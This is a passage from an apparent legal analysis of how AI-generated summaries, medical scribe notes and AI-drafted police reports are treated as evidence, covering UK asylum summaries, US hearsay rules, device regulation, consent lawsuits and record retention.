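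The Wingate order also shows how a judge who never uses AI can unknowingly rely on an AI summary. A judge reading a clerk's memorandum assumes that the clerk has read the file. If the clerk used AI to condense the file, perhaps nobody has read it, and the judge will not know unless the clerk says so.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses AI summaries to help decide asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworkers who decide the claims. A separate tool searches and summarises policy information about an applicant's country.

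The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week test phases in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 in each phase worked without them. The participants logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts.

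Specialists checked all the summaries before the caseworkers saw them and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. The review therefore did not test how the removed summaries would have affected decisions. The 23-minute saving counts only the caseworkers' time, not the specialists'.

Of the 26 users who answered the first survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. About 23%, presumably six people, were not fully confident in its contents. The summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said they saved less time as a result, presumably because they had to search for each passage themselves.

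None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision. According to the Home Office, they thought a summary could not do so because it did not replace any stage of the process. Their answers are weak evidence that summaries have no influence, since people are unlikely to notice when a summary has led them to overlook something.

The 32% time saving implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. At a page a minute, 49 minutes is about enough to read a 50-page transcript once. The caseworkers may have saved time by rereading less or by skipping pages, and the published figures do not show which.

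The Home Office then introduced the summaries more widely in April 2026, according to the newsletter article *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). The article reports that the department later checked 203 summaries and that 45 (22%) failed. If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 16% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. However, the checkers may have applied a different standard from the pilot's, and some failures may have been minor.

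The campaign group Open Rights Group investigated both tools for six months. In October 2026, its *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. This is the most important difference from the pilot, in which specialists checked every summary before anyone used it. Caseworkers now have to find the errors themselves, which takes up time the tools are supposed to save.

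The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation. It has promised to publish updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the independent borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. Accounts differ on whether the summaries come from OpenAI's GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced both and might reduce the failure rate.

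The main argument for the tools is that they could reduce delays. Asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average when the Home Office published its evaluation in April 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a specialist information service. Waiting is hard on applicants and expensive for the government, which houses many of them. But Open Rights Group argues that checking the output adds work, and that errors could move the backlog from the Home Office to the courts. Saving 23 minutes on each case would not be worthwhile if it led to even a small number of extra appeals, since each appeal takes hours of lawyers' and judges' time.

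People who decide disability claims also have a lot to read, because the evidence is often a long medical file. The US Social Security Administration has used a tool called IMAGEN to help them find relevant evidence in medical records. Like a summary, such a tool can miss something, but it directs them to the record itself rather than a paraphrase.

### The duty to consider the evidence

Officials relied on summaries long before AI, and courts have generally accepted this within limits. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The US Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, but that subordinates may sift and analyse it first. Officials could arguably use AI summaries in the same way, provided they still weigh the evidence rather than just adopt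 the summary.

In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister decided to recommend a land grant after reading a departmental briefing that left out a mining company's submissions about a uranium deposit on the land. The High Court of Australia found the decision invalid because the law required the minister to consider those submissions, even though the minister did not know about them.

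Neither case binds a British court hearing an asylum claim, but the Australian reasoning applies naturally to AI. If a summary omits something an official must consider, and the official reads nothing else, the official has not considered it. It should not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the summary. The Home Office's best defence would be that its caseworkers also read the transcript, so it matters whether they actually do.

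It is difficult to prove what a decision-maker read. When the *Morgan* dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the court ruled that the traders should not have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he had studied the record. It compared him to a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about how he reached a decision. The rule protects decision-makers' independence, but a person with a right to have the evidence considered may have no practical way to show that it was not.

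In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a program that presents information from applications in a spreadsheet. As Felsky and Eltis note, Canada's Federal Court held that the question was whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". They describe the case as involving generative AI, although the department has denied that Chinook uses AI at all.

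That approach works well when the error appears in the reasons. Suppose an asylum seeker says in her interview that police detained her twice, and the summary mentions only one detention. If the refusal letter says she described only one, her lawyer can compare the letter with the transcript and prove the mistake. If the letter says only that her account lacked detail, the omission may have led to that finding, but the error would be visible only in the summary, which she has never seen.

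An applicant whose claim is refused can generally appeal to a tribunal that looks at the evidence for itself, so the tribunal may reach the right result without discovering what went wrong. This protection is valuable, but she may wait most of a year for it. It also doesn't correct mistakes that benefit the applicant, because she has no reason to appeal if a summary leaves out a serious contradiction and the caseworker grants the claim.

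### Telling the people affected

According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI to summarise their case. A legal opinion described by the Electronic Immigration Network objects that applicants do not see these summaries, which may "filter out" crucial information. The opinion also argues that the Home Office may have a heightened duty to investigate how well the tools work before using them in asylum decisions.

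Judges have better reasons for keeping their preparation private. Their deliberations are traditionally confidential, and if they had to disclose every summary, losing parties might challenge rulings over errors that had no effect. Under the Canadian council's 2026 guidelines, the court as an institution should be ready to explain which AI tools it uses, how it evaluated them and what safeguards apply. This would let lawyers challenge a tool that is generally unreliable, but it would not let them find a mistake in their own case.

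The argument for confidentiality is much weaker for a summary of an asylum interview. The summary is supposed to contain only what the applicant said, not the caseworker's view of it, and Illingworth notes that applicants can already correct the interview record. The Home Office could send the summary with that record and invite corrections to both. The applicant is most likely to notice that a second detention is missing. Someone might have to translate the summary, and waiting for a reply could delay the decision by more than the 23 minutes saved, but the applicant's corrections would catch some errors before they led to a refusal.

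## Clinical notes and chart summaries as evidence

A note that an AI scribe drafts during a visit becomes part of the patient's official medical record once the clinician signs it. Patients can usually read the note's account of what they said, and lawyers can often put the record before a jury without calling the clinician as a witness.

Unlike a clinical note, a chart summary is made later, by running the whole file through AI software so that a clinician, insurer, expert or lawyer does not have to read it all. It usually has no more official standing than a summary of a deposition.

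Suppose the injured worker in the valve case sees a doctor two days after the accident. He tells her that he fell when the valve burst and that his right shoulder has hurt ever since. She asks about earlier shoulder trouble, and he answers, "It used to get a bit stiff in winter." The AI scribe drafts "Patient reports chronic shoulder pain," and the doctor signs the note. A year later, the company wants to use that sentence to argue that the accident did not cause his injury.

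### The patient's words

A clinical note that records what a patient said contains two layers of hearsay, the patient's statement to the doctor and the written account of it. Rule 803(4) of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits the patient's statement if it was made for medical diagnosis or treatment, is reasonably pertinent to it, and describes medical history, symptoms, or how the symptoms began or their general cause. The reasoning is that patients who want the right treatment have a motive to tell the truth.

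The worker could use this exception to prove that his shoulder has hurt since the fall. The company does not need the exception to offer his answer about stiffness, because a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it.

The exception generally does not cover statements about who was at fault. Under the official notes to the rule, a patient's statement that a car struck him qualifies, but his statement that the driver ran a red light does not. LSU Law Center's *Entry in the Regular Course of Business*, an older guide for medical practitioners, would exclude the patient's whole description of the accident, because investigating accidents is not part of a doctor's regular business. It advises doctors to avoid entries that do not directly concern care.

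If a worker mentions during a medical visit that nobody ever checked a valve, a doctor typing her own note would probably leave the remark out, but an AI scribe might include it. The lawyers would then have to argue over whether to remove it.

Rule 803(4) also helps only with statements that the patient made. The worker mentioned occasional stiffness, and the scribe turned it into chronic pain.

### Whether the note is a business record

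Courts usually admit the written account under Rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for records of a regularly conducted activity. The medical chart is a practitioner's key business record, according to LSU Law Center's *Business Records Exception to Hearsay*. The record must have been made at or near the time of the events, either by someone with knowledge of them or from information that such a person supplied. The organisation must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice.

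A records custodian can prove all this with a written certificate. The judge should still exclude the record if the opponent shows that the source of its information, or the method or circumstances of its preparation, indicate that it is untrustworthy.

Unutzer observed in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* that appellate courts have had little exposure to AI scribes. Lawyers therefore have to argue from the wording of the rule. A clinic that uses a scribe at every visit can easily show a regular practice. The timing also favours AI notes, because the software produces a draft within minutes, while a doctor working alone may write up the day's visits that evening.

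The knowledge requirement is harder to meet because the software has no knowledge of its own. But the doctor was in the room, and a judge could reasonably treat what she said aloud as information she supplied. Whether the requirement is met then depends on where each sentence came from.

| Sentence in the signed note | Where it came from | Did someone with knowledge supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Right shoulder tender to touch." | The doctor examined the shoulder and said so aloud | Yes |
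| "Patient reports chronic shoulder pain." | The software reworded the patient's answer | Only for the answer, not for "chronic" or "pain" |
| "Left shoulder moves normally." | Nobody examined the left shoulder | No |
| "Patient consented to recording." | A template added it to every note | Not unless someone asked him and confirmed the entry |

A judge can exclude one sentence and admit the rest of the note, which would be a sensible way to handle the statement about the left shoulder.

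The trustworthiness condition raises a broader problem. According to the legal text *§ 33.10 Business Records*, the rule's drafters attributed the reliability of business records to systematic checking, to regular work that produces "habits of precision", and to businesses' experience of relying on them. An AI-drafted note that nobody reads has not been checked. Software that works regularly can still make the same mistake every time. The clinic relies on the note to treat the patient and bill for the visit, but that is poor evidence of accuracy if errors rarely come to light.

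The worker would have to prove the problem. Electronic record systems commonly log when a clinician opened, edited and signed a note. A 400-word note takes about a minute and a half to read at 250 words a minute. If the doctor signed it eight seconds after opening it, or signed twenty notes in two minutes, the log is good evidence that she did not read what she signed. Published error rates for AI scribes would help the worker less, since most come from other products or older models.

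Even so, most judges would probably admit the note and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. They are used to admitting charts, and human-written notes contain errors too. The worker's best chance would be to challenge the single sentence, especially if ten years of earlier records contain no shoulder complaint.

### What the doctor's signature adds

The signature identifies the person responsible for the note. It also authenticates the entry under Medicare's rules, and Unutzer points out that it does so whether or not AI helped write the note. State medical boards have similar expectations. The North Carolina Medical Board (2018), in a position statement it amended in January 2026, wants every entry to include a date and the author's identification, which may be a unique electronic identifier. The company can therefore present "chronic shoulder pain" as the doctor's record without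 having to defend the software.

But a signature is weak evidence that the doctor read the sentence, and signing can't give her knowledge of an examination that never took place. If the worker's lawyer calls her as a witness, she probably won't remember one visit among thousands, though she can describe her usual practice. If she admits that she usually signs drafts without reading them, her signature adds almost nothing to the note's reliability.

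In a related dispute, *Raphael v. Mantei*, a patient asked a Washington State court for the audio of her telehealth visit. The American Medical Association (AMA) and two state associations stressed the importance of review, arguing that the audio was only a temporary tool and that only the final note reflects physicians' "professional judgment". Henry reported in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that the judge ruled for the clinic in August 2026. The associations' argument is convincing when a doctor has edited the AI draft, but a note she signed unread contains little more of her judgment than the draft did.

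A signature therefore does not make up for a doctor barely reading the draft, and it makes the lack of review harder to notice because other clinicians, insurers and lawyers see a note that looks like any other signed note. UTHealth Houston's guide for clinicians, *Introducing*, describes the AI scribe as essentially "invisible to the payers", who care whether the documentation reflects the visit. A payer that doesn't know which notes began as AI drafts has no particular reason to question them.

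If the doctor later finds the mistake, she should correct it without overwriting the original. *Using AI medical scribes*, published by the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, recommends an addendum or amendment that shows what changed, who changed it and when. A Texas rule requires the original text to remain legible. The jury may therefore see both versions, much as it may see both answers when a deposition witness changes testimony. A correction made the week after the visit will look more credible than one made after the lawsuit began.

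US health privacy law also gives patients a right to request amendments to their records, as Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* (2026) notes. The clinic may refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. However, patients have to read the note to use this right, and few would see why the word "chronic" might matter in court a year later.

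### When the chart is silent

Lawyers also use charts to prove that something did not happen. Rule 803(7) allows a party to use the absence of an entry as evidence if the organisation regularly recorded matters of that kind and the opponent does not show a lack of trustworthiness. The company might argue that if the worker had complained of numbness in his hand, the complaint would appear in the note.

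AI scribes make it harder to infer that a patient never mentioned a complaint because it is missing from the note. The model that Asgari and colleagues tested omitted several relevant details per note on average, so if nobody reviewed the draft, the software may simply have dropped the complaint. Doctors leave things out as well, but a doctor who writes her own note has had a chance to decide what belongs in it. A lawyer who wants to rely on an omission would be wise to find out first who wrote the note and how carefully anyone reviewed it.

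### Summaries of a whole chart

By the time of the lawsuit, the worker's chart is 1,200 pages long. The company's insurer uses AI to condense it to four pages, and one line of the summary reads "Long-standing right shoulder condition." This is slightly worse than the scribe's wording, "chronic shoulder pain."

The insurer would struggle to get this summary admitted as a business record, even if it makes one for every claim. The insurer did not make it at or near the time of the treatment, and none of its staff had first-hand knowledge of the shoulder. Courts are also wary of records that a business prepares with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad's accident report as a record made in the regular course of business, because its main use was in litigation rather than in running the railroad.

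Rule 1006 offers another route, since 1,200 pages may well be too many to examine in court. But "long-standing" would have to be a fair description of what the chart contains. A lawyer will usually do better to use the summary to find the important pages and offer those as evidence.

The summary can still determine the outcome of the claim. An insurance adjuster who believes the shoulder problem is old may offer half of what the injury is worth. If the worker's lawyer has also read only a summary, the lawyer may recommend accepting. If the worker accepts, the case ends without a judge considering whether the sentence was admissible.

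It can also shape a medical expert's opinion, because experts often judge the cause of an injury partly by when the symptoms began. An expert who reads "long-standing" first may interpret an ambiguous scan as wear and tear. The opposing lawyer can ask at deposition which pages the expert read.

Treating clinicians also use chart summaries, and can copy an error from a summary back into the chart. Suppose the worker's new surgeon reads an AI summary before an appointment and copies "long-standing shoulder condition" into the signed note. The chart now has entries by two doctors that seem to confirm each other, though both come from one misworded answer. A later summary would draw on both entries and might present the condition as better established. Finding the mistake would require tracing each entry to its origin, which is harder if the clinic has deleted the audio of the first visit.

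### Rules for people who review claims

Few rules seem to address AI summaries of charts directly. Rules on AI in health insurance mostly concern who makes the decision. For example, a California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision, and any AI tool must take account of the patient's history. A clinician who reads only an AI summary before deciding might meet the requirement for a human decision but miss part of the patient's history.

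*Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*, a page on Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, describes a lawsuit in which patients in California allege that the national insurer wrongfully denied claims by using an algorithm. Their complaint alleged that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, which Cigna has disputed. The case concerns automated denials, not chart summaries, but like a note signed in eight seconds, it raises doubt about how much human judgment the decision involved.

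A federal statute requires the Social Security Administration to consider all the evidence in a disability claimant's case record, but this helps only claimants who can show that the agency overlooked some of it.

California has a more useful rule that predates generative AI by decades. Section 4628 of its Labor Code covers the medical reports that doctors write to resolve disputed workers' compensation claims. In principle, the doctor who signs the report must personally take the patient's history, review and summarise the earlier records, and draft the conclusions. Someone else may excerpt the records, but the doctor must then review the excerpts and make whatever further inquiries are necessary. A report that breaks these rules is inadmissible, and nobody has to pay for it.

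The section refers to help from other people, not software, so a doctor could argue that it does not apply to AI at all. That reading would defeat the section's purpose, because it would let the doctor leave to AI work that could not be left to an unsupervised assistant. The better reading is probably that AI may excerpt the records on the same terms as a person. Even then, the doctor has to review only the excerpts, and so could miss a page the AI left out. The duty to make further inquiries helps only if something prompts the doctor to look.

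### What medical regulators expect of the signer

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national body for the US state boards that license and discipline doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) lists clinical documentation among the tasks that AI can help with, and warns of risks if doctors use AI without proper guardrails and understanding. According to TMLT, the federation holds physicians fully responsible for everything in their documentation, however they produced it, and discourages automatic signatures on AI-generated text.

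The policy binds individual doctors only if their state board adopts it. An automatic signature would also conflict with Medicare's rules for hospitals, which require the author to take a specific action to verify the entry.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objected that the federation's principles would make the physician "solely liable" for harm, according to Law360. Ehrenfeld would hold responsible whoever can best reduce the harm. For a misheard answer, that is usually the doctor, who was in the room. For a scribe that fills empty template fields with invented findings, it is more plausibly the vendor, because one software change could prevent the error in every clinic.

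The federation is now considering more detailed rules. In May, it announced a workgroup that will draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards on topics including documentation, practitioners' oversight duties and disclosure of AI to patients (FSMB, 2026).

Two months later, a group of organisations urged the federation to go further. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) argued that oversight should be "substantive, not symbolic", and that boards should require documentation of when clinicians override or reject AI output. Such documentation would be valuable in court. If the worker's doctor had a record of correcting a third of her drafts, the company could show that she usually reviewed them before signing. But the requirement could also encourage trivial edits, made only to leave a trace of review.

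### When a scribe becomes a medical device

Medical device manufacturers have legal safety duties, and higher-risk devices need outside certification before sale. Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device therefore affects how much testing it has had before its notes reach a court.

On July 29, 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out when an AI scribe counts as a medical device in Great Britain. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) bases the test on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a visit for a clinician to review is not a medical device, nor is one that drafts a discharge letter or suggests billing or diagnostic codes for conditions that somebody named aloud.

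A product becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests without a clinician's approval. A disclaimer does not change this if the sales material promotes such features. Marketing alone can also make a product a device. One of the agency's examples works exactly like an ordinary summarising scribe, but it is a device because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

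In its guidance, the agency recognises that generative AI may produce output beyond its intended purpose, including fabrications. An invented diagnosis does not by itself make a scribe a medical device, but the agency expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose.

The Royal College of Physicians criticised the decision. It called AI scribes "inference machines" because they determine which information is important enough to include. It also warned that clinicians and hospitals would bear more of the responsibility for inaccurate notes, and that regulators might treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. The industry body techUK disagreed, and its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomed the clarity.

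The college is right that summarising involves judgment. Describing a condition as "chronic" is a clinical inference, whatever the scribe's manufacturer intended. But the loss of independent certification may matter less in practice than the college suggests, because many scribes probably did not have it. Earlier guidance from the National Health Service (NHS) required suppliers on its registry to register their products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and the law requires certification by an approved body only from Class IIa upwards.

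Because no device rules apply to ordinary scribes, responsibility falls on the people who use them. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders co-signed by the MHRA's chief executive, makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving AI output before it is used for patient care. It also asks hospital boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust machine output too readily, and to secure contractual rights to monitor performance when a vendor updates its model. These are expectations for management, and the letter does not suggest how long a proper review should take.

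Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that HSSIB, England's health safety body, has opened an investigation. Its findings could show whether clinicians are doing the checking that the letter assumes.

US law excludes some decision-support software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or similar signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on it. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on this exclusion. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

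An AI scribe that only drafts a note makes no recommendation, so it would normally fall outside device regulation even without this exclusion. If it also suggested a diagnosis, it would need the exclusion, and would be more likely to qualify if the doctor could see which parts of the conversation led to the suggestion.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration similarly does not regulate scribes that only convert a conversation into a written record, but it treats a scribe as a medical device if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician did not mention. Ahpra, the national agency that regulates health practitioners, holds clinicians responsible for checking the accuracy of AI-generated records.

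### Lawsuits over consent to recording

Several groups of US patients have sued over AI scribes, mostly for recording them without permission. One of these suits also alleges that the notes contained false statements about consent.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in late November 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reported that Saucedo learned from the notes of a July appointment that a clinic had recorded it with Abridge, an AI scribe. According to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025), the complaint alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when no such conversation had taken place. It also alleges that the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording when Saucedo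 complained. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation.

If the allegation is true, the consent sentence is clearly a record that a clinic makes regularly but nobody should trust. The clinic could easily show that every note contained it. But a sentence that appears automatically is not evidence that anybody asked the patient for consent, and if it also appeared in notes of visits where nobody asked, that would show the method was unreliable. A clinician who remembered asking could still testify to it. The audio would be better evidence than the note or the testimony, because it would show whether someone asked before or during the recorded conversation. The complaint alleges that the clinic told Saucedo the audio file could remain on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion.

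The suit seeks damages, an order barring use of the tool without proper consent, and corrections to medical records. According to the suit, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California's privacy act allows $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. That figure is theoretical, because the case would first have to succeed as a class action and the patients would have to prove they had not consented.

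On April 8, 2026, three patients brought a similar proposed class action in federal court against Sutter Health and the organisations behind MemorialCare, which also used Abridge. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the patients received no clear notice that an AI platform would record their visits and send the audio outside the clinic. Its overview bases the case on this lack of notice and valid consent, and does not allege false consent entries. The claims under California law look stronger than the federal Wiretap Act claim because California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. The federal act generally requires only one participant's consent, and the doctor was a participant.

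EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reported in April 2026 that the Sharp case was still open and that Abridge's website offered clinicians a script for asking permission. The script may help show that a consent process existed, but not that a particular doctor used it. No ruling on the merits of either California case appears to have been published by early December 2026.

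Suits have followed in other states. A class action filed in Pennsylvania claims that healthcare providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, 2026). In Ohio, a parent alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital recorded visits without telling the family, and that the vendor used recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, November 2026).

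## What must be kept, disclosed or may be withheld

No general US rule requires anyone to keep the material behind an AI summary. The injured worker could probably settle the argument over "chronic shoulder pain" by playing the audio of his visit, if the clinic still had it. Whether such material survives usually depends on the software's settings, the vendor's contract and whether anyone foresaw a lawsuit. Whether an opponent can obtain what survives depends on other rules.

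### What one summary leaves behind

*AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, a guide for hospital lawyers by the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that a single recorded conversation can produce audio, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs. The list should also include prompts and human edits.

| Item | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Audio or video | What people said, and who said it |
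| Raw transcript | Whether speech recognition or the summarising step caused an error |
| Prompts and settings | Whether someone asked for a slanted or very short summary |
| First draft | What the software wrote before anyone edited it |
| Edits and later drafts | What the reviewer changed |
| System logs | Who opened, edited and signed the text, and when |
| Final text | What people relied on |

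Someone who has the audio and the final text can find fabrications and omissions, but can't tell whether the software or the reviewer introduced them. Comparing the first draft with the final text shows what the reviewer changed, but not whether either version is accurate. Someone with only the final text can only look for contradictions within it or with other evidence. Running the software again can't replace a missing first draft, because it requires the source and may produce different wording.

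Depositions raise fewer problems because the certified transcript remains available. The prompts used to generate the summary matter mainly if someone needs to find out why it was wrong.

### The dispute over recordings of medical visits

Most, perhaps all, US hospitals delete a visit's transcript once the clinician has finalised the note, according to a December 2025 article by Goodman and Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of the article, adds that many hospitals never receive the audio from the vendor. Hospitals don't publish their retention policies, so the claim rests on conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks.

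The main motive for deleting transcripts is fear of malpractice suits. If the hospital deletes the transcript at sign-off, the clinician can use it for editing, but it is gone before a patient's lawyer would normally file a claim. Privacy is a better reason. Patients mention relatives, money and trouble at work, and a stolen transcript would expose remarks that no clinician would put in a chart. Foley & Lardner also warns about the cost of storing recordings and reviewing them in a lawsuit or audit.

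Storage is the weaker part of that last argument. One health system used AI scribes for more than 2.5 million visits in a year. If each visit lasted 20 minutes and produced 3,000 words, a year of transcripts would take up roughly 45 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Compressed audio would take up about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Review is expensive, though, because a lawyer would need 20 minutes to listen to each recording.

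Goodman and Morgan favour keeping more than the AI note. In their hypothetical example, a patient describes back pain that is "like fire across the side" and hurts to touch, but doesn't get worse with movement. The AI note records only musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy. The missing details could point to shingles without a rash, but a second doctor who reads only the note has no reason to consider it. Hospitals also need transcripts to measure how often finished notes contain errors, which almost nobody has done.

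A transcript can also protect the doctor, for example by showing that she warned the patient about a side effect that the note omits. Patients increasingly record visits on their phones, so a hospital that has deleted its own copy may have only the note to set against the patient's recording.

IPCSG lists several compromises from the article. Hospitals could permanently remove identifying details, keep some transcripts only for quality improvement, which may shield them from lawsuits, or ask legislators for new protections. Researchers could use de-identified transcripts, but they wouldn't help the worker because nobody could find his visit among them. He would gain more from a rule that kept the recording until patients have had time to read the note and ask for corrections. AI companies keep de-identified transcripts and audio to build future products, which weakens the privacy argument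 for making hospitals delete theirs.

### Whether a patient can ask for the draft

Under the federal privacy rules known as HIPAA, patients can generally see and copy the records in a provider's "designated record set". This set includes medical and billing records, and any other records the provider uses to make decisions about patients, even if a vendor holds them.

The signed note plainly qualifies. Whether a draft or transcript does is arguable. If the worker's doctor goes back to the transcript a week later to decide whether he needs a scan, she has used it to make a decision about him, and he has a good claim to a copy. If nobody opened it, the clinic could argue that it was only a step in producing the note. The Washington State judge in *Raphael v. Mantei* refused to give a patient the audio of her visit, but other courts need not follow that ruling.

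A patient's right of access under HIPAA covers only what exists, and HIPAA does not set a minimum period for keeping medical records. A provider generally has 30 days to answer a request. Some vendors may delete audio in about that time, so a patient who wants a recording should ask for it quickly.

### When deletion becomes punishable

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic information. It applies if a party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to protect it, and cannot restore or replace it.

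If the loss hurt another party, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm. The judge must find that the party who lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it before imposing the severe measures: telling the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, dismissing the case, or entering judgment against that party without a trial.

Suppose the safety investigator who interviewed the valve technician by video worked for the factory, and the meeting software deleted the audio after 30 days. A worker had just been badly hurt, so the factory should have expected a claim and switched off the deletion. Questioning the technician again would not recover what she said in the interview. The judge might bar the factory from using the software's summary, or let the jury hear how the audio disappeared. Leaving a default setting alone looks like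 carelessness, which does not justify the severe measures, but shortening the retention period after the accident would look much worse.

The worker's clinic isn't a party to his lawsuit, so it usually has no duty to keep audio for the case unless it receives a subpoena. Even if he later sued the clinic, it could argue that nobody foresaw a lawsuit when the doctor signed an ordinary note. A general wish to avoid malpractice claims is not the same as expecting a particular one. But if something goes badly wrong during a visit or the patient complains the next day, the clinic should stop deleting the audio. Foley & Lardner warns that a litigation hold may cover audio and other source material as well as the finished note. Most malpractice cases are in state courts, where the rules on lost evidence vary.

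### What California and Utah require of police

Some police forces use AI to draft reports from body-camera audio, which an officer then edits and signs. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the technology is "deliberately built to obscure" which parts the software wrote. Police reports in general can become the de facto record in a criminal case. A public defender quoted by the California State Senate said that "too often, police narratives become the default truth".

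Since SB 524 took effect in 2026, California's Penal Code section 13663 has required every police agency to have a policy that AI-assisted reports must name the program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of the report. According to a California Legislature analysis, the officer's signature verifies that the officer reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct".

The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* defines a first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* goes further than the digest and tells agencies to keep every draft. The law firm also describes a required audit trail that records who used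 the AI, who made changes and which video footage the software used.

Suppose a driver tells an officer, "I had a beer with lunch," and the final report reads "Driver admitted to having several drinks." If "several drinks" appears in the software's first draft, the software introduced the error and the officer missed it. If the draft said "one beer", a person made the change, and the defence lawyer has different questions to ask. The draft doesn't prove what the driver said, so the video is still needed for that.

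California also does not treat an AI draft as the officer's own statement, so a defence lawyer can't present the software's words as something the officer said. Similarly, the Second Circuit in *Greenfield* would not attribute an agent's characterisation to a witness. The lawyer could presumably still use the draft to show how the report was produced.

Utah's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is less strict. It requires agencies to have an AI policy, AI-assisted reports to carry a disclaimer, and each report's author to certify having read and reviewed it for accuracy. It does not require agencies to keep the first draft, so a defendant can learn that AI helped write a report without being able to see what the AI wrote. An author can also sign the certification without reading the report, just as a doctor can sign an unread note.

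Hospitals could adopt the California approach without keeping any audio, since a first draft is a page or two of text. Doctors might object that a patient's lawyer would use errors against them that the doctors had already corrected. A clause like California's, under which an unsigned draft is not the signer's statement, would partly address that concern.

### Summaries that lawyers make

A lawyer's AI summary of a deposition is usually work product. An opponent can get work product only by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. Judges protect a lawyer's mental impressions even more strongly.

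Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) cites two federal rulings from California, *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) and *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), that protected prompts written by lawyers. Both were suits against AI companies, and neither concerned a deposition summary. But the same reasoning applies, because a lawyer who asks software for "every answer suggesting that the inspection was skipped" reveals a theory of the case. Opposing counsel also has no real need for the summary, because both sides have the transcript.

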